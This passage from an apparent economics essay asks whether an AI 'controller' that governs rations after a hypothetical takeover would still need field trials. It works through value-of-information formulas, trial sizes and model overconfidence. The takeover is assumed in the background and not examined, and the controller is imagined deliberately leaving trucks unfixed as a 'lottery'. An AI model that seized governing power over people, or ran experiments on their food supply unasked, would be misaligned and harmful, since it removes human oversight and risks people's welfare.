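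Accidental departures from a policy are also usually small. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that firms stay at badly wrong prices for long, because inflation constantly changes their real prices and the firms see what happens. But *The ignorant monopolist redux* describes how a seller can reach a profit-maximising price while learning only about demand near that price. A controller that saw only small departures from its policies would similarly learn to adjust those policies, but might never discover that a completely different one would work better.

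Tighter control would remove many accidents. If better maintenance cut failed deliveries from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, collecting 20 failures would take 500 weeks (almost ten years) instead of five. Some staggered rollouts would also end, because software updates can reach everyone at once. Storms would continue, but a controller with spare trucks and local stores of food could stop them from affecting rations. A controller could still learn the effect of a fixed rule under the special conditions that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe, but it could not count on those conditions.

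At first, a controller would have an offsetting advantage because it could record accidents that today's governments overlook, along with their causes. It might learn a lot this way before it fixed the trucks. It could also leave some trucks unfixed on purpose, though that would amount to running a lottery. In either case, the accidents would be new exogenous variation, so if the controller needed them, the claim that simulation and prior data can replace field experiments would be false.

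### When a trial is worth its cost

A controller that could run trials would still not want to test everything. Information is valuable only if it might change a decision. Suppose an action has a forecast net benefit of 0.05 per person. The controller will take the action anyway, so a perfect test would help only if the true benefit turned out to be negative, and what it would save is the harm avoided. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the average saving is

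value per person = σφ(m/σ) − |m|Φ(−|m|/σ)

where m is the forecast benefit, σ is the standard deviation of the forecast, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −x. The formula also covers actions with a negative forecast, where a test might reveal a benefit that the controller would otherwise miss.

With σ = 0.10, the chance that the action does harm is about 31%, and perfect information is worth about 0.020 per person. With σ = 0.02, the chance of harm is about 0.6%, and perfect information is worth about 0.00004 per person. Making the forecast five times as precise cuts the value of a test by a factor of about 500.

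A real trial has some standard error s, so the formula uses σ²/√(σ² + s²) in place of σ. This quantity measures how far the trial is likely to move the forecast. If outcomes vary between people with a standard deviation of 1, a trial with two groups of 200 has a standard error of 0.10. The table shows what that trial would be worth for a policy that affects ten million people.

| Forecast benefit | Standard deviation | Perfect information, per person | 400-person trial, per person | 400-person trial, ten million people |
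|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0016 | 16,000 |

If the trial costs 10 units per participant, or 4,000 in all, it is clearly worth running when the forecast is uncertain. It is also worth running when a precise forecast puts the benefit near zero, because the controller cannot tell which choice is better. If the policy affected only 10,000 people, the trial would not be worth running in any of these cases.

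If a controller's forecasts became five times as precise, most of the trials that people now run might be a waste, which is a serious argument for something close to the replacement claim. Today's AI forecasts are not that precise. The best typically miss the effects in economics trials by about 0.12 standard deviations. Even with much better forecasts, a controller that governed millions of people would still find it worthwhile to run trials of closely matched options. Those trials would be worth less if the effect was likely to drift soon afterward.

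People may also make a trial less informative if they know what the controller wants to learn. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers may turn down an offer in order to influence later prices, and the seller often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful. Similarly, a district that expected a riot to restore its rations would have a reason to riot during the trial.

### When the model misjudges its own accuracy

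The formula uses σ from the controller's own model, so a confident but wrong model also gives the wrong value for a test. If the controller uses a standard deviation of 0.02 when the correct value is 0.10, it values the information at 0.00004 per person instead of 0.020. The seller who was certain that demand was 16 − 4p would calculate that a trial was worth nothing, when it was worth 9 dollars a day.

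A controller could check its stated confidence against the results of past trials. If its errors were typically five times as large as it had stated, ten trials would be enough to detect the problem. But past trials cover only the kinds of action that people tested before the takeover. If the controller then followed a fixed policy, checking its later forecasts would test its model only on the actions it chose.

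A careful reasoner would take this into account. If the seller initially gave a 1% probability to demand being 10 − p, a thousand days of correct forecasts at a price of 2 should leave that probability at 1%, just as more ration data left the controller's odds unchanged.

Even a suspicion that small can justify a trial. The seller expects to lose about 3.91 dollars in revenue from a day at 3 dollars, but it also sees a 1% chance of gaining 9 dollars a day afterwards, which is worth 0.09 dollars a day. If one day settles the question, the trial pays for itself in about 44 days. Similarly, a controller that stated a standard deviation of 0.02 but allowed a 1% chance that it was really 0.10 would value perfect information at about 0.00024 per person, six times as much as without that doubt.

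This remedy requires the controller to assign some probability to the truth, or at least to being badly wrong. To catch errors it has not imagined, it could pick some policies at random and test them even when its model implies that the tests are worthless. Suppose that one policy in twenty rests on a serious error, and that each trial is large enough to reveal one. A hundred such trials would have about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error. They would miss most of the others, but the controller would learn that its stated confidence was too high and that it should test more. If all hundred trials came out as forecast, the controller still could not rule out serious errors in about 3% of its policies.
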